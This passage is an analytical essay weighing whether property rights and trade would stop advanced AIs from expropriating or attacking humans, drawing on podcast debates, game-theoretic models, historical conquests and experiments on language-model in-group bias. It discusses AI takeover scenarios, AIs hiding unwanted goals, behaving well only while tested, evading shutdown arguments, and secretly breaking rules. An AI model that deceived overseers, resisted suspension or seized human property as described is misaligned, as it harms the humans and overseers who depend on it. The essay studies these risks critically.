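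Peace also has to hold for a very long time. A 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's later book on uploads argued that a small risk of conflict in each generation of uploads could add up quickly, because uploads might live through years in a single day. Filan raised a similar worry about AIs, supposing that each had a 0.5 percent chance of attempting some expropriation and that one attempt would make others more likely. If 200 AIs each had this chance independently, the probability of at least one attempt would be about 63 percent. Assadi agreed that this was "somewhat concerning", but thought that other AIs might police the offenders to protect the property system. If they punished a failed theft, property could even become more secure.

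### Wages as a reason to solve alignment

Assadi also claims that giving AIs property rights would encourage companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AIs pursue the goals their developers intend. A company can now keep everything its AI earns. If the AI owned its wages, the company would recover the cost of training it only if the AI chose to pay, so companies would have a direct financial reason to build AIs that want to benefit them.

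Filan wondered why the danger of a revolt wouldn't already be reason enough. Assadi answered with the example of Nat Turner's slave rebellion in Virginia in 1831, after which the state legislature debated whether to abolish slavery. Someone compared keeping slaves to running a tiger farm, which may be profitable for the farmer but endangers all the neighbours. An AI company likewise bears only part of the risk it creates. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 million and prevents an expected $500 million of damage, of which only $50 million would fall on the company. The company has no financial reason to pay for it. It would have one if the measure also led the AI to hand over an extra $200 million in wages.

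The incentive is real, but it rewards companies for AIs that pay, and an AI that pays is not necessarily safe. An AI with other plans might pay reliably for years because paying allowed it to keep operating. Filan had this kind of deception in mind when Assadi suggested that it would be fairly easy to train a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to give its wages to Anthropic. Assadi asked whether he would predict serious difficulty once AIs could complete ten-hour tasks. Filan declined, and guessed that six-month tasks were a more likely threshold. METR, which measures the length of tasks AIs can complete, reported in November 2026 that public models had reached up to 27 hours. Nobody has been able to test whether these models would choose to give away their wages, because AIs still can't own them.

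Another question is why anyone would build such AIs. Filan had asked Salib this in an earlier episode, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), and Assadi remembered Filan asking whether AI rights were secretly a proposal to pause AI. Assadi partly agreed, saying one could see his plan as a "conditional pause proposal" that takes effect only if alignment is hard. As a compromise, the law could give the developer a fixed share of the AI's earnings, and Filan found something like a 10 percent tax believable. But a guaranteed share weakens the developer's incentive to align the AI, because the developer receives that money whether or not the AI is aligned.

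Filan's most serious challenge was that if a company can make an AI hand over its wages, it can presumably also make the AI do anything else the company wants, including leave humans alone. Property rights would then add little to human safety. Assadi agreed that there would be much less point in property rights if alignment were guaranteed to last forever, but he doesn't think it will last. He expects that people and AIs will copy and modify successful AIs many times, and that the AIs' values will drift because they are not stored in a separate file that stays fixed while the rest changes. He imagines a gradual change from a period in which alignment keeps humans safe to one in which property rights do.

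Hanson's 1994 essay gives a reason to expect AIs to drift towards keeping their wages. He argued that when minds can pay to copy themselves, the lineages that earn the best long-term return on their wealth will become the most common. AIs that gave their wages to humans would have less to spend on copies than AIs that kept them. The first AIs might therefore give generously to humans and still have descendants that give nothing. This strengthens Assadi's answer to Filan, because property rights would be useful once the generosity had gone. But it also makes the wage incentive look temporary. The incentive would mainly affect early AIs, which Assadi already expects to be easy to align, and would have much less effect on later ones that humans may not have built.

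The transition would also require AIs to own property before their values drifted, when companies would still have obedient AIs and little reason to give up what those AIs earned. Many people oppose such rights on other grounds. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that legal personhood for today's most advanced AIs would be unjustified and disastrous. Others, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, worry that rights would make it harder to justify switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law could recognise an AI's rights and still let humans suspend it, as long as they saved its state so they could restart it later. This would give humans some protection if Assadi was wrong about a particular AI. But AIs would probably feel safer about their property if humans could suspend them only after a fair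 hearing, and a hearing might take too long in an emergency.

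## The case that protection lasts while trade pays

Salib and Goldstein argue for a more limited protection than Assadi does. In their account, AIs leave humans alone because trading with them is worth more than fighting them, so the protection lasts only while humans have something to sell. It doesn't depend on anyone worrying about setting a precedent.

### A game in which both sides attack

The argument starts with a game between two players, humans and AIs. The AIs have some goals that humans don't share, and they can plan around what humans will do. They also have moderate power, meaning that humans can't reliably control them but the AIs can't be sure of winning a war. Each player either attacks the other or ignores it. Humans attack by shutting an AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. AIs attack by doing anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own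 goals. A more limited attack is risky, since an AI that killed only the chief executive who planned to switch it off would then face everybody else.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring humans. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

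The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order reflects the assumptions that the winner can use the resources the loser would have used, that war destroys wealth, and that attacking is better than being attacked. Humans have a reason to attack even an AI that is ignoring them. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would rather run one that shares 80 percent, and the law lets it delete or retrain the first. Threatening such an AI with punishment achieves little, because it already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation might be a less hostile game, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

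### Why a right not to be harmed is too weak

An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or harmed, much as anti-cruelty laws protect animals. In the version of the game that tests this, humans can still make an AI work for them all day, but they have to treat it somewhat better. An AI that obeys gets 1,500 instead of nothing, and humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI now prefers obeying to fighting, which would give it 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting the AI to ignoring it, which would give them 3,000. The AI therefore obeys, but this peace would collapse if humans became kinder and left the AI alone, because the AI could then get 5,000 by attacking.

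This peace is also fragile. Suppose that attacking a passive opponent is worth 3,999 rather than 5,000. The right only moves value from humans to AIs, so the two sides have 3,999 to divide. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to ignoring it. Together they need more than 4,000, so no division satisfies both.

Humans would have a reason to break their promise too, since everything the right gives AIs comes from humans. If humans also expected AIs to become stronger, they might want to attack while they could still win. An AI that understood this would have little trust in the right.

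### Many small trades

A contract is different because both sides gain from it. For example, if a seller values some goods at 1, a buyer values them at 6, and the price is 3, the seller gains 2 and the buyer gains 3. Courts solve the commitment problem by removing the profit from cheating. An AI also needs property rights to keep what it earns, and the right to sue people who damage its computers, since otherwise people could threaten it instead of making it offers.

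Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because a breach would leave no court to hear the case. But a court could enforce a deal in which an AI develops a vaccine in return for some computing time. The two sides could make many such deals but fight only one all-out war. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and ends all trade. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, which is more than it would have gained by attacking at the start.

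This calculation treats a distant gain as equal to a gain today. If each trade is instead worth only a fraction p of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3 ÷ (1 − p), which is greater than 5,000 only if p is greater than 0.9994. Below that, no number of trades is enough, so Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say that dropping the assumption would generally just mean that more trades were needed. If the parties trade daily, an AI has to value gains a year away at about 80 percent of gains today, which seems achievable. If they trade once a year, it has to value them at 99.94 percent. The model also fixes the prize at 5,000, although humans who grew rich through trade would have more to steal. On AXRP, Salib said that leaving out the discount rate was unrealistic and that he would like game theorists to study the problem.

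Even if trade is valuable enough, war remains possible, because an AI that expects humans to attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. The contract rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which trade and war are both stable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while humans could still force AIs to work for nothing. By giving up that profit, humans would show that they meant to keep the peace.

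They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that commerce makes people less willing to fight. But the groups studied had similar abilities, and neither side expected the other to become useless.

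### What humans could still sell

The economic theory of trade gives a reason to think AIs might keep hiring humans even once they are better at every job. Suppose Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice would lose $500 in fees by doing the work herself, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Betty is half as fast. Betty has a comparative advantage in preparing tax returns, meaning she gives up less than Alice does to prepare one.

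Unlike Alice, an AI can copy itself, so it may not run short of time, but it could run short of computer chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. To add invented figures, suppose an hour of chip time spent searching for primes is worth $100 to the AI, and steering a robot to maintain its servers would take an hour of chip time. The AI would gain by paying a person anything less than $100 to do the maintenance, even if the person took all day. If the AI became ten times better at finding primes, the person's work would be worth $1,000 to it. Human labour can therefore become more valuable as AIs improve.

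However, this depends on chips staying scarce. If the AI can get another hour of chip time for $20, it will never pay a person more than $20 to save an hour of chip time. On AXRP, Filan raised the further problem that explaining a job to a person could cost more than the work was worth. For example, the servers might be so delicate that a cleaner could use one kind of broom on some parts but not on others. Salib agreed that such costs could prevent trade, and that an oversupply of human workers could push their wages down to almost nothing.

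Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to become more efficient than humans at every task they value, though perhaps later than many people think, because some training data is hard to get and robots may be clumsy at delicate work. Even then, they think comparative advantage could preserve demand for human labour for a very long time, possibly indefinitely. They point out that farming and manufacturing shrank as shares of the economy when they became more efficient. Work that still needed slow humans might similarly take up a growing share of an economy full of AIs. They say that none of this is guaranteed, and that their proposal would stop protecting humans if human labour lost its value.

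### When taking beats trading

Comparative advantage ensures that there is some job a person could usefully do, but not that the job pays enough to live on. Suppose a person's work is worth $20 a day to an AI, but the land and energy that keep the person alive would earn the AI $50 a day. Even if the AI paid no wage, it would gain only $20 a day from trade. If it took the land and energy, it would lose the work but still be $30 a day better off, before counting the cost of fighting. The AI would therefore gain by taking them if fighting cost less than $30 a day.

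Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit. An AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". An AI short of chips would have less reason to, because people don't need advanced chips to survive. They suggest that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors and so be limited by chips instead. This is possible, but chip factories also need land and power, so an AI that wanted ever more chips could end up wanting the land and power that humans need.

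The destruction caused by war provides some further protection. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40 percent from fighting and would prefer any peaceful division that gave it more. But if the AI were certain to win and the war destroyed only 1 percent, the AI would get 99 percent by fighting, and humans could offer it very little reason not to.

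A person whose work was worth too little could still rent out land. The AI might pay $45 a day for land that earned it $50, and both would benefit. But it would save $45 a day by seizing the land, and the owner's labour would no longer give it a reason not to. The owner would then be a pure rentier. Assadi thinks the AIs' fear of setting a precedent would protect such people.

Assadi's claim is stronger because it covers people who have nothing to offer. Salib and Goldstein's is easier to defend because their AI only has to compare the profits of trade and war. It doesn't have to expect that what happens to humans could later happen to it. Their argument can also work if there is just one AI, which they think is plausible at first, whereas Assadi's needs AIs that have reason to fear each other. But if AIs do basically all the work, as in Filan's picture of 2100, Salib and Goldstein's argument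 gives humans little or no protection.

Protection might fail before trade stops being profitable. If both sides can see a date in the near future when trade will end, they will expect war then, and each will want to strike first, so the war may start now. Filan suspected on AXRP that everyone would see the date coming, because engineers can improve AIs faster than anyone can improve humans. Salib thought people should be "medium worried" about this. He pointed out that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance, but buying coffee is cheaper. This is a good example of peace between very unequal powers, but that peace depends on Guatemalans continuing to grow coffee.

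Salib accepted that protection lasts only if the end of trade is at least not obvious in advance. Relying on this is uncomfortable, because research showing that human work would soon be worthless could then help start a war.

### When rights raise the risk

Salib and Goldstein also describe how their proposal could backfire. Suppose a moderately powerful AI would attack immediately if it had no rights, but it is given rights and trades instead. It uses its earnings to buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Eventually it becomes so powerful that it would lose little by fighting humans and gain nothing by trading with them. It then attacks, and humans have no hope of winning. If the AI had not been given rights, humans might have won the earlier war and learned not to build such AIs.

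They still think rights are more likely to reduce the danger than increase it. Humans can control weak AIs with or without rights, and rights would not restrain an AI that was already overwhelmingly powerful. For moderately powerful AIs, they argue, rights at worst delay a war that was practically certain. But if such an AI would probably have stayed quiet, or its developers would probably have caught and retrained it, then war was not practically certain, and granting the AI rights could create a new danger.

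They would attach duties to AIs' rights to stop AIs from growing too strong. AIs could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, or invest in weapons or political influence, and might have to keep records of how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped an AI to escape control, even if it had harmed nobody yet. AIs would also have no right to copy themselves freely. Humans could prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips in case of war, which would hurt AIs much more than people. These measures make sense, but a court can fine an AI only while the AI has reason to fear the court, and an AI that would soon have no such reason would have the most to gain from a secret violation.

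### Barnett's case for freedom

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett, who had disagreed with Kokotajlo about the conquest of the Americas, draws on Salib and Goldstein's work but emphasises honesty more than they do. An AI that reveals unwanted goals today risks being shut down or modified, so it has a reason to hide them. If it could own property and make contracts, it could pursue those goals openly. Like Assadi, Barnett thinks an AI of roughly human ability that wanted paperclips would do better to buy them than steal them. He would combine these rights with some security controls, and would not let AIs do whatever they asked.

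One commenter compared this to giving burglars money so that they no longer have to sneak around at night. Whatever the law forbids, some AIs will gain by secretly doing it. The commenter imagined an AI that could double its wealth by releasing a virus that killed the people it worked with, at a 40 percent risk of getting caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth on average. The police would have to catch such AIs more than half the time to make the crime unprofitable.

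Barnett answered that people with very different preferences mostly live together in peace, and that good laws could give most AIs a reason to do the same. The commenter thought he was underestimating how much humans want to fit in, a desire future AIs may not share. Barnett is right that an AI with property has more to lose, but whether it obeys the law still depends on how likely it is to get caught.

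Other critics think the main disagreement is about how AI will develop. Barnett expects AIs with unwanted goals to appear before any of them could take over the world by force. These critics say he assumes that capabilities will grow gradually and be spread among many systems, so that each AI remains weaker than the society around it. If one system pulled far ahead within a few months, it might never have to choose between buying paperclips and going to prison, because nobody could arrest it.

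## The case that AIs would keep property rights for themselves

Even if no single AI pulls far ahead, humans could lose everything to a society of AIs that deal honestly with one another. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of two AIs that agree to leave each other's things alone unless they negotiate a trade. They don't also need to agree that most of the Earth's resources belong to humans, who could not put up much of a fight. Yudkowsky and Soares call that further agreement a "joint hallucination" and expect all AIs to prefer to do without it.

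### The hen and the mice

Assadi expects that an AI that robs humans will frighten other AIs. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* replies that nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn concludes that he is a thief. Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison to argue that observers can distinguish how someone treats one class of creature from how he will treat another.

The man's neighbours feel safe partly because they will never be in the hen's position. An AI that expects newer AIs to outclass it may be less sure that it will never be in the humans' position. The hen also never had a legal claim to the eggs, whereas humans in Assadi's scenario own property under the same law as the AIs. A closer comparison might be a man who empties the bank account of a neighbour with severe dementia. The victim can neither work nor retaliate, but anyone who heard about it would hesitate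 to lend the man money. However, some of this distrust comes from sympathy for the victim, which AIs may not feel.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that legal ownership can't stay far out of line with ability. They imagine a city whose founding laws give most of its property to ordinary mice. The human residents have to obey whatever the mice decide by running over a board with options written on it. They don't claim to know when or how this arrangement would end, but they predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power. They think humans who legally owned most of a world full of superintelligences would be in the same position as the mice.

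Helpless owners don't always lose their property. A baby can inherit a company, and the adults who run it usually don't steal it, because courts and relatives are watching and the baby will eventually be old enough to sue. The mice have no such protectors, so the example assumes that none of the capable residents would gain by defending the mice's property rights. Assadi disputes that assumption in the case of AIs.

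The mouse city example is more convincing about how tempting it would be to rob humans. If humans own 90 percent of all wealth, robbing them makes AIs ten times as rich on average. If humans own 1 percent, AIs gain only about 1 percent. A slight fear of being robbed next might deter AIs from taking the 1 percent, but probably not the 90 percent. Humans would be most tempting to rob early on, while they still owned nearly everything, and their safety then would depend more on the AIs being too weak to succeed than on their fear of being next.

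### Inspecting minds and building enforcers

Guive Assadi lists three rules that could replace the current system of property rights. A single AI might own everything, which is plausible mainly if one AI outgrows the rest of the world very quickly. Property rights might cover only the entities that are best at coordinating. Or they might cover only AIs, just because they are AIs.

The argument that AIs would respect each other's property but not humans' rests on ways of establishing trust that AIs might share only with each other. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that AIs could inspect each other's minds. An AI could then check whether another planned to rob it, instead of guessing from how the other had treated humans. If their minds proved hard to read, AIs might redesign themselves to make this easier. Two AIs could also oversee the building of a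 third that both trusted to represent them. Humans couldn't join such a deal because they couldn't propose a trustworthy design or tell whether a proposal was honest.

Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal, for two reasons. The first is private information. For example, an AI might find a flaw in a rival's security and demand a larger share of a data centre in return for not exploiting the flaw. Describing the flaw would prove that the threat was real, but the rival could then repair it. The second is the commitment problem. An AI may sincerely intend to keep an agreement and still break it after a year of further training, so an inspection would have to reveal how the AI would change as well as what it wants now.

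He also doubts the inspection would work, because neural networks are "opaque even to themselves". The billions of numbers that determine an AI's behaviour do not include a readable list of its plans. Assadi sees some value in sharing these numbers, but he isn't sure it would give AIs an advantage over humans, since scanners can examine human brains too. He agreed with Filan that researchers already understand the insides of AIs better than neuroscientists understand brains. Filan thought engineers could also design AIs to be easier to inspect, though he admitted the trend so far was to "make the box bigger". Two AIs could run copies of each other through thousands of test situations, which nobody can do with a person. But a copy might recognise that it was being tested and behave well only until the test ended.

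Assadi calls jointly built enforcers "treaty bots" and finds them the most intriguing of these ideas. But one builder could secretly include a back door that a less sophisticated builder might not find. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would be left out for much the same reason. If weaker AIs couldn't check a treaty bot either, they would have to keep judging stronger AIs by their behavior, and might take the robbery of humans as a warning.

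These replies make it unlikely that all AIs would act as one, but they do less to show that humans would be safe. AIs could quarrel, hide information and own separate property, and still trust each other enough to divide what humans own. An AI society with serious coordination problems would badly need property law, which could exclude humans. Assadi needs the narrower claim that AIs would predict each other's behaviour from past behaviour, including how they had treated humans.

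### Another leap like language

On AXRP, Filan raised a broader possibility than mind inspection. AIs might find a new way of making and keeping agreements that less capable agents cannot use, much as language let humans make promises and bargains that other animals couldn't take part in. Filan reasoned that humans, as the first species to build a technological civilisation, are probably not much smarter than a species has to be to build one. It would therefore be a strange coincidence if they had already found every important way of cooperating.

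Assadi answered that something else, such as aiming projectiles, might have made humans smarter than they needed to be. He agreed that humans were very unlikely to be near the limit, but thought further progress might come from gradually better communication, without another leap.

Filan's clearest example of a possible leap was accurate simulation of other agents. Assadi said he would like to simulate a potential business partner in a thousand scenarios to check for fraud. He thought humans could still take part, because an AI could simulate an uploaded human or train a model on data about an ordinary one. This would help an AI decide whether to trust a human, but the human would still have no way to check the AI. A human owner who fears robbery needs to know whether to trust the AI, because it is the stronger party.

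They also discussed merging two minds into one, which Assadi thought people mention because it sounds cool. Another candidate was acausal coordination, in which parties who can't communicate still cooperate because each can predict how the other will reason. Both thought this was plausible if the parties can simulate each other. Filan said he didn't know what the next leap would be. He asked for some leniency because he was describing something humans might be unable to understand, and Assadi gave him "some degree of a pass".

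Assadi then gave four answers, beginning with the possibility that no further leap will happen. This may be true, but neither Assadi nor Filan had a good way to estimate how likely it was. Filan could point to only one earlier leap.

Assadi's second answer was that large differences in sophistication don't prevent peace between parties who started out under the same property system. Someone selling ice cream on a beach might not understand Amazon's corporate structure even after ten years of lessons. Amazon has elaborate software and hundreds of thousands of workers, but it doesn't take the seller's stock. The seller does business at the level he understands, and Assadi expects humans could do the same with AIs. Filan thought this was a good argument that very few differences are step changes, but a bad argument that no step changes are left.

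The comparison also leaves out who enforces the rules. Police and courts that Amazon doesn't control protect the ice-cream seller, and their staff are not much more capable than he is. If AIs staffed the courts, his safety would depend on those AIs having a reason to protect him. The seller also needs to understand only his own small business, while humans who lived on dividends would depend on companies whose accounts they couldn't follow.

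Assadi's third answer was that some AIs would be unable to make the leap, and would fear being next if the others robbed humans. Their fear matters only if the stronger AIs need something from them. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs might go on strike, and that the stronger ones could lose more from this than they gained by taking human property. Filan noted that the strongest AIs might also hold back if they expected a further leap to leave them behind. But the leaps must end at some point, and after that only the threat of a strike would restrain the strongest AIs.

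A new ability might also spread among AIs as a software update. Every AI could then have it within weeks, which would make all AIs insiders and all humans outsiders. Assadi's best defence may be his point earlier in the conversation that simple, repetitive jobs suit small, cheap models. Such models might never be worth upgrading, but they also might not be sophisticated enough to own property or organise a strike.

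Finally, Assadi suggested that humans might improve themselves enough to take part. Filan expected AIs to be easier to upgrade, because engineers can design them for it, whereas brains didn't evolve to be upgraded. Assadi answered that humans would have so much capital at risk that an upgrade could be worth buying even if it cost far more than upgrading an AI. This is persuasive if the upgrade arrives in time. But humans would be vulnerable until then, and might have to buy the upgrade from AIs that would gain more by refusing to sell.

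If each of the four answers had an even chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all four are wrong would be about 6 percent. The errors are probably not independent, because very rapid progress would make a leap more likely, help it spread to every AI, and leave less time to upgrade humans.

### Ants and pigs

Humans did not extend property rights to animals, and people who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) replied that ants could do a lot of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes. She estimated that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. In her view, people don't hire ants because nobody can explain the job or the payment to them. This obstacle wouldn't apply to AIs and humans, because they will be able to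 talk to each other.

Filan thought the ants were still a good comparison, because the jobs that advanced AIs wanted done might involve ideas as far beyond humans as a joint-stock company is beyond an ant. Grace had anticipated this objection, and argued that a deal doesn't have to use the smarter party's most difficult ideas. Just being able to tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful.

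That offer also shows how little trade might protect. Ants that left a kitchen in return for a plate of honey would save their lives but lose the kitchen. An AI that made the same offer to a homeowner would be taking the home. Grace's argument is about whether humans would be useful to AIs, and she acknowledged that their usefulness might not last. Ants can do many things humans can't, while AIs may eventually be able to do everything humans can. Humans would then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to humans.

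Pigs are a harder case for Assadi, because a failure to communicate doesn't explain how people treat them. Filan pointed out that animals in some sense understand "don't kill me", even if they don't understand land ownership. People know that a pig wants to live, and kill it anyway. Assadi replied that there is no reciprocity, since animals don't respect the rule against killing either. Pigs and cattle sometimes kill people, and he thought chickens would too if they were the size of dinosaurs.

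Filan answered that Assadi's own argument relied on a different kind of reciprocity, in which AIs spare humans because the AIs worry about how smarter AIs will later treat them. By the same reasoning, humans should spare pigs because they worry about how AIs will treat humans, but most humans don't spare pigs.

Assadi had a better reply, which was that most people have never considered that their behaviour might set an example for AIs, whereas AIs will certainly know that newer AIs are coming. He wondered whether he should go back to being vegetarian. Filan's impression was that vegetarians are more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but still a minority. One person's diet will hardly affect what AIs learn from humanity, but an AI in a large society could make the same excuse for joining a robbery, because its own part might barely change the precedent.

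Pigs differ from humans in a way that favours Assadi. They have never had legal rights of this kind, so killing them doesn't break a rule that people rely on for their own safety, whereas AIs that robbed humans would cancel rights that humans already held under a shared law. The treatment of pigs is therefore better evidence of what AIs would do if they built a separate property system from the start, since they might never think of including humans in it.

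Assadi also observed that people want pigs in particular, because little else is as good to eat. By contrast, an AI looking for raw materials would gain little by killing humans, because most of the matter they control is outside their bodies. It would gain far more by taking what they own, so this is some reassurance about human lives but not about their property.

### AIs against humans

The third rule, property for AIs alone, needs no new technology, only that AIs expect each other to follow it. Assadi thinks this is less likely than it sounds, because most ways of dividing the world, even natural ones, don't lead to war. He asks why the sides would be AIs and humans rather than several alliances of both. Once humans were more fully obsolete, the rival alliances might consist entirely of AIs.

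He expects mixed organisations to make human and AI property harder to separate. For example, an AI might manage a human's farm, using a loan from a bank that humans and AIs own together. If a new law cancelled the human's title, the AI manager could lose its job and the bank could lose its collateral, so the affected AIs would have their own reasons to object. But a carefully written law could give the farm to another AI along with the debt and the manager's contract. A registry could also record whether each owner was human, though some cases would be awkward, such as uploads, whom Filan would count as human. Mixed ownership makes excluding humans more complicated and probably slower, but not impossible.

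Assadi claims that denying AIs rights would make "AIs against humans" the obvious dividing line, because every AI would have the same grievance. He compares this to slave revolts, which often led to indiscriminate killing of free people. In the Third Servile War, a revolt against Rome, slaves crucified captured Roman citizens. In 1804 Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who became the first emperor of Haiti, ordered the killing of all the French there.

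These cases are good evidence that slavery can unite people against everyone who is free. They are weaker evidence about AIs, because the rebels had suffered terribly and many presumably wanted revenge. An AI with no such feelings would join a revolt only if it expected to gain. Even if AIs had rights, humans would still be a recognisable group with property worth taking.

Assadi adds that AIs don't yet seem to have a particularly alien culture. He finds most leading models' values much closer to his own than the average person's. One person's impression of how models talk is a poor guide to how they would treat people. Several research groups have tested whether language models favour AI or human partners.

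### Experiments on whom language models favour

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five language models wrote their own versions. The same models then recommended one item from each pair of human and machine descriptions, without being told who had written which. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. They also had 13 research assistants make the choices, to check whether the machine versions were simply better.

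| Items | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-4's text, chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The models chose machine-written text more often than people did in five of the six comparisons. The gap was very large for products, but only six people judged each set of items, and Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary. If AIs made most purchases, such a bias could cost human sellers a lot of money even if no AI intended to harm them.

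Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to test whether each model preferred its own writing. After adjusting for each writer's popularity and each judge's general liking for machine text, the preference was 1.9 percentage points. The range of uncertainty ran from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may have been no preference at all. The models did share a taste for machine-written text. This is closer to what the exclusion argument predicts than each model favouring its own writing would be, but liking the same product descriptions is very different from forming an alliance.

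The result also changes direction when models are told who the author is. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one short story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 models which version fitted the style better. Without labels, the models chose each version about equally often. With labels, they chose GPT-4's version 29.8 percent of the time when it was correctly labelled AI and 64.1 percent when it was falsely labelled human. The difference in favour of supposed human authors was 34.3 points among models and 13.7 points among people.

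Neither experiment asked a model to divide anything between humans and AIs. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) came closer by having 64 AI agents allocate points. In one version of the task, the agents chose from 13 ways to split points between two recipients. The middle option gave each recipient 12 points, and the first gave one of them 18 and the other 6. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose close to the middle on average. When one belonged to the agent's own group and the other to a rival group of AIs, the average choice moved to about the fourth option, which gave 15 points to the agent's own group and 9 to the rival. The groups were arbitrary, so the agents had no good reason to favour their own. This favouritism disappeared when the researchers described the other group as human.

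This is the opposite of what we would expect if AIs naturally allied against humans, but it should give property owners little comfort, because the points were worthless and an agent that divided them fairly gave up nothing of its own. The exclusion argument also doesn't require AIs to prefer other AIs, since an AI with no such preference could still rob whoever was least able to resist.

Such preferences also depend on a model's training text. *Social Priors* (2026) compared versions of the language model OLMo trained on prosocial or antisocial descriptions of people who use AI assistants. The models then played trust games, in which a player sends money to a partner who may send some back. After ten exchanges in which the partner reciprocated, the model trained on antisocial descriptions sent $7.30 to an ordinary person but only $3.70 to a user of AI assistants. The model trained on prosocial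 descriptions sent about $8.60 to either. If training text can change whom a model trusts this much, the preferences of present models are weak evidence about the AIs that might run an economy decades from now.

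## What happened to the property of conquered peoples

The conquest argument assumes that a group that takes power will also take the property of the people it defeats. Guive Assadi thinks history mostly contradicts this, since the British in India, the Mongols and the conquistadors all left the people they defeated some of their property. Filan objected that the Romans often enslaved people who refused to surrender. Assadi asked whether the Romans had taken most of the land in Gaul and enslaved everyone there, and Filan agreed that they surely hadn't.

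Assadi also tries to explain the worse cases. He thinks conquerors tend to take more when they are much more advanced than their victims, and that rational takings have often happened between groups that shared no legal system. If he is right, humans who had lived under the same property law as AIs for decades would be much safer than people who met an invading army. But he isn't a historian, and the evidence supports some of these claims much better than others.

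Conquerors can seize a great deal of property without having much better technology than the people they conquer. The Normans who invaded England in 1066 were about as advanced as the English and shared their religion. Yet by 1086, the year of the royal survey known as Domesday Book, William I and his followers had taken most of the English nobility's land. The peasants mostly stayed where they were, because the new lords needed people to farm. The political theorist Yves Winter notes in *Conquest* that English kings continued to cite conquest as the source of their authority until the early sixteenth century.

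### Conquerors who needed workers

Assadi's most vivid example of restraint comes from northern China. Some Mongols reportedly wanted to kill the inhabitants and turn the country into pasture. Yelü Chucai, a Khitan adviser whom Assadi mistakenly called a Mongol nobleman, argued that they would do better to tax the Chinese and let them keep working. The Mongols took his advice.

Self-interest prevented total expropriation in this case because the Chinese produced something to tax. But a human rentier in an economy run by AIs would produce nothing. The AIs would already be doing all the work on the rentier's farm, so they would lose no harvest by seizing it.

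In Mexico, the Spaniards kept parts of the old order. Assadi told Filan that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because the country was easier to run when everyone already agreed on who was king. One of the emperor Moctezuma's daughters, whom the Spaniards baptised as Isabel, received the town of Tacuba in 1526 as an encomienda, a grant of the labour and tribute that a community owed. Mexican governments were still paying a pension to some of Moctezuma's descendants in the early twentieth century. Tlaxcala, a state that had given Cortés many of his soldiers, kept its own town government and some of its lands under Spanish rule, although the Spaniards broke other promises to it.

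Ordinary people had much less protection. An encomienda gave a Spaniard the right to people's labor but no title to their land, so a farmer could keep his field and still owe weeks of unpaid work. In Peru, from the 1570s, the viceroy made certain provinces send about a seventh of their adult men to the mines each year, mostly to Potosí, a system that lasted until 1812. Epidemics, war and overwork also killed most of the population. Estimates for central Mexico vary widely, but many historians think the population fell by around 90 percent within a century, and Spaniards acquired much of the land the dead had farmed. Assadi's examples of nobles who kept their estates therefore leave out most of what people lost.

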